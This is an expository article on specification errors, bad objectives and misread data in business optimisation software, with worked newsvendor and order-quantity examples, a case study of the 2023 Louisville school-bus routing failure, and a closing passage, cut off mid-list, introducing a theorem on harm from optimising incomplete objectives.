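# Specification errors, bad objectives and ambiguous data in deployed optimisation software

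## How optimisation software makes a decision

A business gives optimisation software, or an optimiser, a number to maximise or minimise, usually profit or cost, and a description of what the business can do. The optimiser then searches the allowed decisions for the one that scores best. Shops use optimisers to decide how much stock to order, and hotels and airlines use them to set prices. An optimiser with no programming faults can still lose money if the problem it solves differs from the problem its owner has. Any such difference is a specification error, and it may lie in the goal, in the description of the business, or in what the stored data mean.

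The modern form of the method came out of military planning. In the summer of 1947, the mathematician George Dantzig was working at the Pentagon on planning for the US Air Force, where there were far more feasible plans than anyone could compare. *The Cult of Optimization*, in The Ideas Letter, recounts that those in charge relied on experience and on rules that cut down the options. Dantzig instead wrote the planning problem as a mathematical model and devised the simplex algorithm to solve it. The algorithm worked only if somebody first wrote a precise goal as a formula. Dantzig later recalled that renaming the rows and columns was enough to turn a military model into an industrial one.

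*This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common algorithmic pricing is, using a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 UK firms conducted over the three months to January 2026. About 21% used algorithms to adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and the firms' plans would raise that to 31% within a year. The survey counted simple fixed rules, such as peak and off-peak fares, separately. The definition matters because Bank Underground's *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks* (2026) applies the term "algorithmic pricing" to any data-driven, rule-based process for adjusting prices.

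*Digitaler Handel in Deutschland* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports that 18% of 505 trading firms with at least ten employees were using AI for inventory management in spring 2025. Another use, price optimisation with AI, was being planned or discussed by 47%. The 18% is an imperfect measure of automatic ordering. A shop whose stock system reorders by an old fixed formula may well have answered no, while a firm that uses AI only to forecast, and has a buyer place the orders, may have answered yes.

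### From records to an order

Suppose a supermarket has to decide tonight how many packs of a ready-made meal to order. The decision starts from records of past sales, stock on hand, orders already on their way, purchase costs and delivery times. Planners at this stage see software entries rather than the goods themselves, and Vermorel (2025) calls each entry "a hypothesis about reality" in *Introduction to Supply Chain*. A forecasting program turns the past sales into an estimate of demand up to the next delivery. A useful forecast includes the spread of likely demand as well as its average, and the arithmetic below shows why.

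The forecast then goes into a model, which is the problem written in mathematical form. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) breaks such a model into a few standard parts. The decision variable is the quantity the software may choose, here the number of packs. The objective is the number the software must make as large or as small as possible, such as expected profit. A constraint is a rule the decision must satisfy, such as fitting the order on the truck or staying within a budget. Parameters are the numbers that people or other programs feed into the model, such as a unit cost, a delivery time or an expected demand.

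The model leaves out everything else about the business. Laufer and colleagues point out that a public transport model may represent a bus by its capacity, route and fuel level. A delivery company may give each truck one fixed figure for miles per gallon, although real consumption varies with speed and the number of traffic lights. Someone chose these simplifications, which make the problem solvable and the model useful.

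The solver, a part of the optimiser, now searches for the best allowed decision. For one product, a single formula can be enough. For thousands of products that share trucks and shelves, an exact search may take too long, and the solver may work on an easier version of the problem or stop at an answer that is nearly the best. Laufer and colleagues warn that without a stated guarantee of how close the answer is to the best one, users can end up far from the best decision without knowing it.

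The software produces either an order or a proposal that a person can change. The system described in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, used by an upmarket European supermarket chain, combines a forecast, an optimisation and the current stock level into a proposal for each product, which an employee confirms or adjusts. Deliveries took two to four days to arrive, and each had to last between one and seven days. Employees accepted about 79% of some 11,300 proposals unchanged, although they could not inspect the forecasting or the optimisation.

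People who override the software may be pursuing a different objective. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers five stores of a supermarket chain whose managers consistently modified the automated advice. Managers may do this because the advice looks poor, or because their own incentives differ from the system's objective of minimising cost.

The software sets prices through the same sequence. The decision variable is the price, and the model needs a demand relation, a formula for how the quantity sold changes with the price. Its central parameter is often the price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity sold for a one per cent change in price. The records may arrive by the minute. Lombardelli and Patel note that some theme parks, which once had a weekday price and a weekend price, now set prices from the number of tickets sold so far.

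### The newsvendor problem

The newsvendor problem is the simplest ordering decision that contains all these parts. A vendor buys newspapers in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one, and cannot buy more during the day. Unsold papers are worth little or nothing by evening. Sellers of fashion and fresh food face much the same problem.

Suppose a shop must decide how many units of an item to order. Each unit costs 4, sells for 10 and is worth 1 if left over. Demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30.

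The obvious answer, 100, is too low. The reason appears once one considers the order a unit at a time, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* does. Suppose the shop has decided on Q units and wonders about one more. If demand turns out to exceed Q, the extra unit sells and earns 10 − 4 = 6, which is also what the shop forgoes by not having it: the shortage cost. If demand is Q or less, the extra unit stays on the shelf and loses 4 − 1 = 3, the leftover cost. Write F(Q) for the probability that demand is no more than Q. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as

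6 × (1 − F(Q)) ≥ 3 × F(Q),

and the shop should stop where the two sides meet. Rearranged, that is

F(Q) = 6 / (6 + 3) = 2/3.

In general, the best order is a quantile of demand, which is the level that demand stays at or below with a given probability. That probability is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage cost and the leftover cost. For a normal distribution, the two-thirds quantile lies 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the order is 100 + 0.43 × 30, or about 113.

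| Units ordered | Chance that one more would sell | Expected gain from one more | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75% | +3.73 | 439 |
| 100 | 50% | +1.50 | 492 |
| 113 | 33% | about 0 | 502 |
| 130 | 16% | −1.57 | 488 |

The last column takes a little more work, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Determination of Expected Profit for Newsboy for Uniform Demand* derives it (for normal demand, despite the title). Every unit ordered costs a net 3, since even an unsold one brings back 1. Every unit sold brings 9 more than an unsold one. Expected profit is therefore 9 times expected sales minus 3 times the order. Expected sales fall short of the mean demand of 100 by the average number of customers who find the shelf empty, which is

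σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], with z = (Q − μ)/σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. If the shop orders 113 units, the shortfall averages 6.6 units, so the shop sells 93.4 on average and expects to earn 9 × 93.4 − 3 × 113, or about 502. A shop that knew each day's demand in advance would average 600. The difference of 98 is due to uncertainty about demand, and no choice of order quantity can recover it.

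An order of 113 can also turn out badly even when there are no errors. If only 60 customers come, profit drops to 201, and the shop loses money about one time in fifty. A poor result on one day is therefore weak evidence of a specification error.

The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs. In an MIT OpenCourseWare example, a shoe shop buys pairs at 40, sells them at 60 and clears the remainder at 30. Its shortage cost is 20 a pair and its leftover cost is 10, so it too should order up to the two-thirds quantile of demand, which is 544 pairs when demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

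A shared limit can change every order, including the order for a product that would easily fit by itself. In another example from the same notes, a newsstand with room for 200 copies sells three journals with identical costs and prices. The newsvendor rule, applied to each journal separately, gives orders of 123, 82 and 36, or 241 in all. The best plan within the limit sets all three orders at the same number of standard deviations above their means, 0.59, which gives about 103.5, 67.6 and 28.8 before rounding. Shrinking the original orders in proportion, as most people would, gives 102, 68 and 30, which is close but wrong because it leaves the journals with different chances of selling out.

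### Where people tell the software about the world

A computer will do this arithmetic correctly millions of times, but errors can enter through what people supply.

They supply the goal, which in the running example is expected profit on this item alone, with a shortage cost of 6. But a customer who finds an empty shelf may try a competitor and stay there. If each missed sale costs the shop another 6 in future custom, the true shortage cost is 12, the ratio rises to 12/15, and the shop should order about 125. If the optimiser's formula omits that cost, it will still order 113. The optimiser then has a bad objective, meaning that its best-scoring decision is not the one the owner would choose with full information. Deciding what to include in the objective, and how much weight to give each thing, is a value judgement that a solver cannot make, as Laufer and colleagues stress.

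People also supply the model, meaning the constraints and the account of how demand behaves. Here they assume that demand follows a bell curve with mean 100 and that the newsstand can hold at most 200 journals. If the stand could in fact hold 250, the constraint would be wrong, and the software would still order 200 even though more copies would be profitable. A wrong demand relation does similar damage. The program may assume that customers hardly react to price when they react strongly, or that next week will resemble last week when next week contains a public holiday.

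A program can also make a wrong decision by misinterpreting its data. The newsvendor rule gives a level to order up to, here 113 units, so a shop that already holds 20 fresh units needs only 93 more. But if the 20 in the stock record is a count of cases of six, the shop has 120 units and should order none, while the program still orders 93. The count and the subtraction are both correct, but the program has made a semantic error, which means it has treated a value as meaning something other than what it records. Dates, currencies and product definitions can be misread in the same way.

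These sources can be hard to tell apart. If a purchase cost of 4 leaves out freight, the goal may have been poorly chosen, or somebody may have mistaken a field holding only the supplier's price for the full cost. The distinction still matters because only the owner can correct the goal, while whoever keeps the records can explain what the field means.

### What "optimal" means

When a solver finishes, it typically returns its answer with a status message. The status "optimal" means that no other decision satisfying the encoded constraints scores better on the encoded objective with the encoded parameters. The solver has no access to the real situation, so the status doesn't show whether the constraints, objective and parameters match it. Laufer and colleagues list six problems that users of these methods neglect, including the habit of treating optimisation as a justification for action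 without the context needed to judge it.

The derivation in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on expected profit is sound, but its last line omits the factor σ in front of the shortage term. Copying that line into an optimiser for the running example would make the penalty for empty shelves thirty times too small. Each extra unit would then cost 3 and appear to save at most 0.30, so the best-scoring order would be zero, with an expected profit of 870. A solver would correctly label this order optimal for that formula, but the real profit from ordering nothing is zero.

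Somebody would notice an order of zero, but an order of 113 from a shop that should order 125 looks like any other order.

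## Specification errors and what they cost

The shop that orders 113 units when it should order 125 has a specification error, because its software solves a different problem from the one its owner has. Some difference always exists, because a forecast from a few months of sales will be slightly off even when everybody has set the problem up correctly. Specification error is the difference that would remain if the code did exactly what its designers wrote down, the solver found the best answer, and the program had unlimited data of the kind it already receives.

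### Where the borders run

Estimation error comes from having too little data. If mean demand is 100 and twenty days of sales average 95, another thousand days will bring the average close to 100. Estimation error is harder to separate from specification error when somebody keeps a model simple on purpose. Han, Hu and Shen (2023), in *Deep Neural Newsvendor*, set order quantities with a neural network and split its excess cost into two parts. One comes from random variation in the data, the other from the distance between the best ordering rule and the rules the network can represent. A larger network reduces that distance but reacts more to noise, and in their simulations the excess cost rose again once the network passed a certain size. A shop with two months of data may therefore do well to use a model it knows to be wrong, because correcting the specification error now would cost more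 than it saved.

A programming bug is a departure of the code from its design. The expected-profit formula with the missing σ is a hard case because the error is in the design. A programmer who copies the formula faithfully writes code that matches the design, so a tester who compares the two will find no discrepancy. Many firms have no written design apart from the code, and for them there may be no definite answer to whether such an error is a bug.

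In a solver failure, the search stops at a decision worse than the best one for the encoded problem. Suppose the full problem takes all night to solve, so an engineer merges 500 shops into 20 groups. The solver now finishes in a minute and correctly reports an optimum for the merged problem. The engineer has replaced a solver failure, which the solver would have reported as a gap, with a specification error that is missing from its report.

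Bad luck is a poor result from a good decision, and it is hard to recognise when the events involved are very rare. In the running example, the bell curve implies ten customers or fewer on about one day in 740. If the days are independent, the chance of two such days in the same month is less than one in a thousand, so if that happens the owner should suspect that the curve is wrong.

### Regret

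The cost of an error is its regret, the value lost by taking the software's decision instead of the truly best one. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, define it as

R(w) = v₀(w) − v₀(w*),

where w is the decision taken, v₀ is the true expected cost and w* is the decision with the lowest true expected cost. For profit, the two terms change places.

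In the shop where a missed sale really costs 12, the expected daily cost of shortages and leftovers is 137.6 with an order of 113 and 126.0 with an order of 125. The regret from ordering 113 is therefore 11.6 a day. But the software's formula puts a missed sale at 6, which makes the order of 125 look about 7 more expensive than the order of 113. An owner who corrects the error will see booked profit fall at first, because the benefit arrives later, when customers come back.

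Regret leaves out the 126.0 a day that uncertain demand costs this shop even with the best order. It can be calculated in worked examples and simulations, but a real firm has to estimate it because no firm knows v₀ exactly.

A more accurate prediction does not always lead to less regret. *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization* (Bennouna, Amin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true costs are 1, 2 and 2. A prediction of 10, 1.1 and 1 is much closer to the truth than a prediction of 1, 3 and 100. Yet the closer prediction leads to choosing the third option, for a regret of 1, while the less accurate one leads to the right choice. The paper therefore calls a set of prediction models misspecified only if even the best model in it leads to a worse decision than the truth would. Elmachtoub and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a demand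 model is misspecified whenever no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution, even if the model leads to the right decision.

### Why small errors are cheap and large factors are not

The economic order quantity model shows how forgiving an ordering problem can be. A shop sells D units a year at a steady rate. Each order costs a fixed amount K, whatever its size, and each unit in stock costs h a year to hold. If the shop orders Q units at a time, it places D/Q orders a year and holds Q/2 units on average, so its annual cost is

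C(Q) = K × D/Q + h × Q/2.

Larger orders reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which happens at Q* = √(2KD/h). Now suppose the shop orders k times that quantity. Its ordering cost is divided by k and its holding cost is multiplied by k. Each was half of the minimum total, so

C(kQ*) / C(Q*) = (k + 1/k) / 2.

| Size of each order | Extra annual cost |
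|---|---|
| 10% too large | 0.45% |
| 25% too large | 2.5% |
| Twice the best | 25% |
| 12 times the best | 504% |

An order that is 10% too small raises the cost by 0.56%. The cost curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, where a small relative error e raises the cost by a fraction of about e²/2. Halving the error therefore removes about three quarters of the added cost.

Suppose D is 1,000, K is 20 and h is 4. The best order is 100 units, at an annual cost of 400. If the order is placed as 100 cases of twelve, 1,200 units arrive, which is more than a year's sales. Ordering that way would cost about 2,417 a year, or six times the optimum. The true figure could be higher, since the formula assumes that the goods don't spoil and that the shop has room for them.

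The formula also reduces the effect of errors in its inputs, because it takes their square root. A shop that believes holding costs are twice their true level will order 29% too little and pay only 6% more. If the factor of twelve is in the annual demand figure instead of the order itself, the order is about 3.5 times too large and the cost rises by 88%. Checking for wrong units and missing cost terms is therefore usually a better use of an analyst's time than refining a holding cost from 4.0 to 4.2.

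### What more data can repair

The newsvendor shop again has its original costs, with a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Two programs learn the mean from past demand. One has the correct standard deviation, while the other's is set to 10.

| Days of demand data | Average regret per day, standard deviation correct | Average regret per day, standard deviation fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|
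| 10 | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.2 |

The second program's estimate of the mean eventually becomes exact, and its order settles at 104 instead of 113. More data won't change the order, because the program uses data only to estimate the mean.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a general version of this. They study two ways of fitting a demand model. Estimate-then-optimise chooses the parameters that make the recorded demand most probable, and then optimises. The integrated method chooses the parameters whose orders would have cost least on the recorded demand. As the data grow, each method's regret approaches a constant, and the integrated method's constant is never larger. Both constants are zero if the model is correct and usually positive if it is wrong, though a wrong model can happen to give the right order.

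The program with the fixed standard deviation shows how the methods can differ. The integrated method would produce a mean of about 108.6, which is false but leads to an order of 113 and no regret. A manager who used that mean to plan staffing would be misled. Adjusting one number can't always compensate for every error. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, simulated five products whose assumed means all depended on one unknown number. The model could get all five means right, but it assumed too wide a spread for four products. Regret fell as the data grew when the assumed spreads were nearly correct, but the regret of both fitting methods stopped falling when the spreads were far enough off.

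Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that when the model is correct or only slightly wrong, estimate-then-optimise produces very large regrets less often than the integrated method, apart from a statistical error that shrinks as the data grow. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) add a method that uses no demand curve and takes the decision that would have performed best on past data. It does best when the model's error outweighs the noise in the data, and worst in the opposite case. When error and noise are similar in size, no method always has the lowest regret.

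These proofs assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the expected cost varies smoothly with the decision, which may not hold for a shop. Han and colleagues allow demand to change over time, but their bound on the excess cost then includes an extra term for the change. Most importantly, the proofs assume that the cost function is known. If the software puts the cost of a missed sale at 6 when it is actually 12, then with a correct demand model all three methods will converge on the wrong order, 113, as they get more data.

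### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a shop has room for one of ten new products, all of which would actually earn nothing. The software estimates each product's value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the software picks the product with the highest one, so on average the chosen product will earn 1.54 less than estimated. The average shortfall would be 0.85 with three products and 2.5 with a hundred.

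Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and argued that decision analysts did not properly understand it. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because errors then have less influence on which option is chosen. Their 2007 *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* kept that pattern but replaced the numbers behind it, which had come from a faulty simulation model.

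If ten products are equally worthless, choosing the one with the highest estimate produces a false forecast, but no other choice would have been better. Overestimation does harm when an overrated option displaces one whose value is well known. Suppose the shop already sells a product that reliably earns 1, and nine untried products, each truly worth 0, compete for its place. About 79% of the time, at least one of the nine will have an estimate above 1, and the software will replace the better product with a worthless one.

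Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what similar options have typically been worth, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. If the true values of new products usually vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 should shrink to 0.4. The established product would then keep its place. The correction depends on an assumption about how such products usually turn out, which can be wrong.

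A specification error can make a model overrate some plans more than others, and a search through millions of plans will tend to end at an overrated one. For example, if a routing model allows too little time for boarding, the plans with the most stops will look best.

### The Louisville bus routes

Jefferson County Public Schools, which covers Louisville, Kentucky, was short of bus drivers. In June 2021 it hired the routing company AlphaRoute to plan new school start times and bus routes that would need fewer drivers. The routes took effect on 9 August 2023, the first day of school. Of the bus arrivals GPS recorded that morning, 68% were after the starting bell, though some of these may be false readings. The local broadcaster WDRB reported that some pupils did not get home until nearly 10 p.m.

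The main public account is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit that the district commissioned. It reproduces the form on which AlphaRoute asked for the district's objectives and constraints. Several of the district's answers were guesses with question marks: 60 seconds for each stop, 10 seconds for each pupil boarding, and arrival 15 to 20 minutes before the bell. AlphaRoute's later notes on the form changed these to 30 seconds, 5 seconds and 5 minutes. For a run with 10 stops and 50 pupils, that cuts the time at stops from about 18 minutes to 9. Most buses made three morning runs, so if the district's guesses were right, a bus could be 27 minutes behind by the end of the third. Whereas errors in order size add little to costs, a bus that is five minutes late makes its pupils miss class and delays the next run. A bus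 that is five minutes early does little harm.

Another constraint was too loose. The form let buses drop pupils off up to 40 minutes before school and collect them up to 40 minutes after it ended. Some district staff believed they had told AlphaRoute that this was for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute treated it as generally acceptable in its drafts. If a permission is meant for rare use, somebody has to encode that in the optimiser too, perhaps as a penalty for each minute of waiting or a cap on the number of schools affected.

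The form also left out requirements such as the distance between stops and any extra boarding time for pupils in wheelchairs, although staff may have discussed some of these elsewhere. Prismatic found stops that required children to cross multilane roads without a crosswalk.

The goal had also narrowed. The district had asked for greater efficiency to improve pupils' experience, with later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In AlphaRoute's notes, this became fewer buses and some changes to start times. The plan did well by that measure. It needed 567 buses, whereas the district had run 770 routes two years earlier. But bus mileage, which AlphaRoute had intended to reduce, was 45% higher in December 2023 than in December 2022.

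The number of passengers was also wrong. The district appears to have supplied a list of every pupil eligible for a bus, with no estimate of how many would ride. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only in June 2023, after the start times had been set. Planners who know that many pupils will not ride can safely assign more of them to each bus, and Prismatic cites a district that may assign 150 high school pupils to one run.

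Some of the faults were probably not specification errors. Principals found buses scheduled to arrive late even by the 40-minute allowance, and a plan that breaks its own encoded limits points to a bug or a solver failure. A few sets of directions sent buses across the river into Indiana and back. Nobody could tell from the directions alone whether the search had stopped early or the map data lacked a road.

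AlphaRoute blamed much of the disruption on about 5,000 stops that appeared in the system after it had delivered its solution, without matching updates to travel times. Prismatic replied that at least some of these stops fixed omissions in the original plan, including about 1,500 pupils with no stop and two schools that were almost entirely left out. Prismatic's estimates for the various fixes total roughly 5,000, which would explain nearly all the additions, but neither AlphaRoute nor the district could say exactly why the stops had been added. Louisville Public Media (2024) reports that AlphaRoute disputes the finding about the two schools and parts of the audit's timeline.

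Management made separate mistakes, several of which would have been dangerous even with a sound model. The district dropped a plan to phase in the new start times and introduced them together with new routes and a new school choice system. It largely kept its own transportation department out of the planning. The progress reports it accepted from AlphaRoute contained proposed start times and charts of buses in use, but no route times. Its agreements with the company set no delivery date for the routes. The district had expected them in March and May, but the final version arrived around 17 July, and transportation coordinators worked 35 days in a row to repair it. Several days before school opened, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

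## Bad objectives

The bus plan for Louisville did well on the number of buses, which was a poor substitute for what the district wanted. An objective is bad if it leads to a bad decision, so a crude objective need not be bad. Suppose the newsvendor shop's software minimised the number of leftovers plus twice the number of missed sales. That formula contains no prices or costs, but it leads to the right order of 113 because a missed sale costs the shop twice as much as a leftover (6 compared with 3).

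An objective can be wrong in several ways. It may use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal that matters. It may omit a cost, give a term the wrong weight or cover too short a period. It may also treat a preference as a rule that the software can never break, or allow the software to trade away a rule that it should always follow.

### A target for staying in stock

Suppose the manager of the newsvendor shop replaces the expected-profit objective with a target of having enough stock for every customer on 98% of days. The software now finds the smallest order that meets this target, which is the 98% quantile of demand. That quantile is 2.054 standard deviations above the mean, so the order rises from 113 to about 162.

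The shop now turns away only 0.2 customers on an average day and sells 99.8 units instead of 93.4. But it has 62 units left over, up from about 20. Expected profit is 9 × 99.78 − 3 × 161.6, or about 413, compared with 502 before. The extra sales bring in 38 a day and the extra leftovers cost 127, so the regret is 89.

A shop could still have a good reason to choose 98%. The newsvendor rule, run backwards, gives the shortage cost s at which the target would be right:

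s / (s + 3) = 0.98, so s = 147.

The service target implies that a missed sale costs the shop 147, of which the lost margin is only 6. To justify the target, the manager would have to believe that each disappointed customer costs the shop another 141 in future business, over an item that sells for 10. A pharmacist might accept that figure for an essential medicine, but it is hard to believe for a sandwich. Every service target implies a cost for a missed sale, and a manager can calculate it quickly.

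The phrase "95% service" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the shop does not run out in 95% of its order cycles (here, days), or that it fills 95% of all demand. These measures can differ widely. If the shop has 100 customers a day and the last two leave with nothing on five days out of ten, it has run out on half its days but has filled 99% of demand.

| Objective | Order | Days without a stockout | Demand filled | Expected profit |
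|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected profit | 113 | 67% | 93.4% | 502 |
| Fill 95% of demand | 118 | 73% | 95% | 500 |
| No stockout on 95% of days | 149 | 95% | 99.4% | 446 |
| No stockout on 98% of days | 162 | 98% | 99.8% | 413 |

An owner who wants to fill 95% of demand gives up less than 2 a day in profit. If the programmer takes the 95% to mean the share of days without a stockout, the shop orders 31 more units a day and gives up 55. Both versions of the program will report 95% service.

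### Revenue in place of profit

Suppose a shop sells 200 − 10p units a week at a price of p, and each unit costs the shop 12. Weekly revenue, p × (200 − 10p), is highest at a price of 10, while weekly profit, (p − 12) × (200 − 10p), is highest at a price of 16.

| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | −200 |
| 13 | 70 | 910 | 70 |
| 15 | 50 | 750 | 150 |
| 16 | 40 | 640 | 160 |

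Software that maximises revenue sets a price of 10 and loses 2 on every unit. When it cuts the price from 11 to 10, revenue rises by 10 and purchase costs rise by 120, but only the revenue counts towards its objective.

The harm from maximising revenue instead of profit depends on the unit cost. If demand is a − bp and each unit costs c, the most profitable price is c/2 above the price that maximises revenue, and the regret is bc²/4. In the example, the regret is 10 × 144/4 = 360. If the unit cost were 2 instead of 12, it would be only 10, out of a maximum profit of 810. Revenue is therefore a reasonable objective for a hotel with empty rooms, where one more guest costs little, but a dangerous one for a grocer, whose unit costs are higher.

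### Missing costs, wrong weights and short horizons

An objective can be called profit and still omit part of the cost. Suppose the same shop also pays 3 to deliver each unit, out of a budget that the pricing software does not include. The software still sets the price at 16 and reports a profit of 160, but the real profit is 40. At a price of 17.50, the shop would sell only 25 units but earn 62.50.

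Weights matter when the owner wants two things at once. An owner who cares about growth might have the software maximise profit plus w times revenue. A little algebra turns that objective into

(1 + w) × (p − c/(1 + w)) × units sold,

so a weight on revenue has the same effect on the price as a lower unit cost. With w = 1, the software sets its price as if each unit cost 6 instead of 12. It charges 13, and profit falls from 160 to 70. That is the right price for an owner who would give up 1 of profit to gain 1 of revenue. An owner who would give up only 0.10 should charge about 15.45. Few managers could say offhand which of these owners they are, and a weight that looks like a technical setting may never reach them for a decision.

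The horizon is the period over which the objective counts gains and losses. The newsvendor shop sells a fresh product, so a leftover is worth only its clearance price of 1. If the shop sold tins at the same cost and price, an unsold tin would be worth nearly 4, because it saves the shop from buying one tomorrow. With storage at 0.10 a day, each leftover would cost 0.10 instead of 3, and the shop should stock up each morning to the 6/6.1 quantile of demand, about 164 tins. The 98% in-stock target that was expensive for fresh food is therefore almost exactly right for tins. Software with a one-day horizon that values leftovers at 1 would stock up to only 113 tins and forgo about 34 a day in profit.

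An objective that covers too short a period can also lead software to set bad prices. A clearance sale raises this week's takings but may teach customers to wait for the next sale. If the objective covers only one week, the software will count the extra takings but not any later sales lost because customers are waiting.

### Rules, preferences and who chose them

Suppose the owner of the shop with a unit cost of 12 would rather not look expensive, and somebody encodes this as a constraint that the shop must never charge more than its competitor. If the competitor charges 13, the shop's profit falls to 70. If the competitor clears old stock at 11, and demand at each price stays the same, the software has to sell 90 units at a loss of 1 each. The owner would surely have made an exception in that case, but the software can't unless somebody has written one into the constraint.

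The opposite mistake is to encode a real prohibition as a penalty that the software can trade off against the rest of the objective. Suppose the law caps the price at 15, and the programmer writes the cap as a penalty of 5 for each unit of price above it. The software charges 15.75, because doing so adds 9.4 in profit and incurs a penalty of only 3.75.

Laufer and colleagues explain why constraints are a weak way to express an ethical aim. A constraint does not rank the decisions it allows, and the best-scoring decision tends to lie at the limit. A housing developer that must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, and otherwise maximises profit, will build exactly the minimum. However, some values make poor objectives. Car makers advertise safety as their highest aim, but a car designed only for safety would never move.

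Choosing which goal to maximise and which to treat as a constraint can shape a whole service. If a city paid private companies to run its buses, they would maximise profit while meeting a contractual minimum of service in poor neighbourhoods. A public agency could instead maximise access within a budget. Both formulations include access and money, but Laufer and colleagues argue that they can lead to very different levels of service. People who saw only the finished timetable would not know that someone had made this choice.

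A formulation can also hide whose interests count. Laufer and colleagues imagine a company board deciding how to use its earnings. The board might aim to please investors, but put more into pay if it included union representatives. In another of their examples, a shirt maker minimises the cost of its cloth and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The designer may not have known about the conditions, or may have left them out on purpose. The optimisation model would be the same in either case, so finding out which happened requires evidence about the people who wrote it. Somebody can even choose the decision first and then adjust the objective and constraints until that decision comes out as optimal.

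Many of these examples are imaginary, so they show how value choices can go unnoticed in a model, but not how often this happens. A practical safeguard is to have the owner, and not just the programmer, approve each constraint and weight, stated as a consequence such as "we will sell at a loss if the competitor does".

### The criterion problem

Analysts ran into bad objectives almost as soon as they began using numbers to advise on decisions. In the Second World War, Britain put anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships. The guns were expensive and shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4% of attacks, so they looked like a waste. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018) recounts how analysts then realised that they should have been measuring whether the guns protected the ships, which they could do by spoiling the pilot's aim. Ships under level bombing attack had a 25% chance of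 being sunk if they did not fire and a 10% chance if they did, so the merchant ships kept their guns.

The comparison was observational. A crew caught by surprise would be less likely to fire or to steer clear of the bombs, so the guns may explain only part of the difference. But no amount of data on aircraft shot down could have shown whether ships were safer.

Convoys posed a similar problem. Naval Gazing reports that an attack sank about the same number of ships whether the convoy was large or small, so large convoys at first seemed to offer no extra protection. The analysts then noticed that these losses were a smaller share of a large convoy, and found that a large convoy was only slightly easier to spot. The figures were right, but losses per attack was the wrong measure for deciding how to get ships across the Atlantic.

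After the war, the economist Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, called the choice of objective "the criterion problem". Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually took "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". If several came to mind, he wrote, they tried them all and compromised among the results. He thought quantitative methods might be worse than useless to government and industry unless analysts learned to choose better criteria.

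McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, defines sub-optimisation as a choice among a fairly narrow set of options by somebody below the top level. It is unavoidable in any large organisation because no top manager can choose every delivery route. Departments choose their own routes by their own tests, and a department can improve by its own test while the firm's profit falls. McKean's example is a machinery company comparing ways to deliver spare parts. The company would like to know how each would affect total profit but can't work that out with any confidence. It may therefore settle for the cheapest way to deliver parts within a certain time, ignoring the effect on the cost of delivering everything else.

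McKean also points out that "maximise profit" is an incomplete objective. One policy may earn more this year and another more next year, while a third earns more on average in every year but could bring huge losses. The choice depends on how the firm weighs present against future profit and how much risk it will accept. By this standard, the expected profit in the newsvendor problem is a proxy too, though a good one for a shop that takes the same small risk every day.

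Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, used a naval example to show how to spot a bad criterion. A navy that arranges its escort ships to minimise the chance of a submarine getting through to the convoy could do very well by keeping every ship in harbour. If it rules that out, the best answer is probably a very dense screen of escorts, but the navy could then form few screens, perhaps too few to move enough cargo across the Atlantic. Hitch concluded that a low-level criterion must be consistent with the higher-level aim, and that analysts should beware of any criterion that needs constraint after constraint to stop it giving absurd results.

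Shop software that maximised the in-stock rate would fill the warehouse, so somebody has to add a ceiling such as 98%. A manager could similarly repair the revenue objective by requiring a margin of at least 20% of the price. The software would then charge 15 and earn a profit of 150, close to the best possible 160. But the margin rule almost entirely determines the price, so whoever chose 20% in effect chose the price too.

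Hitch suspected that analysts went wrong more often by avoiding money as a measure than by overusing it. Many preferred physical quantities, such as tons of steel or hours of waiting, even where money was more suitable. That fits the in-stock example, since a manager who had to put a cost on each missed sale would probably not have arrived at 147. Watts, in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, finds that nobody knows a general method for choosing criteria, despite early hopes for operations research, systems analysis and game theory.

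### When optimising a proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about objectives that omit some of what matters. Their model has five premises and covers any optimiser, though they had AI systems in mind.

1. The owner cares about several features of the world, and more of each feature is better.
2. The features compete for limited resources. A cost function rises with every feature, and a state of the world is possible only if its cost stays within a limit.
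3. Each feature has a floor below which it cannot fall.
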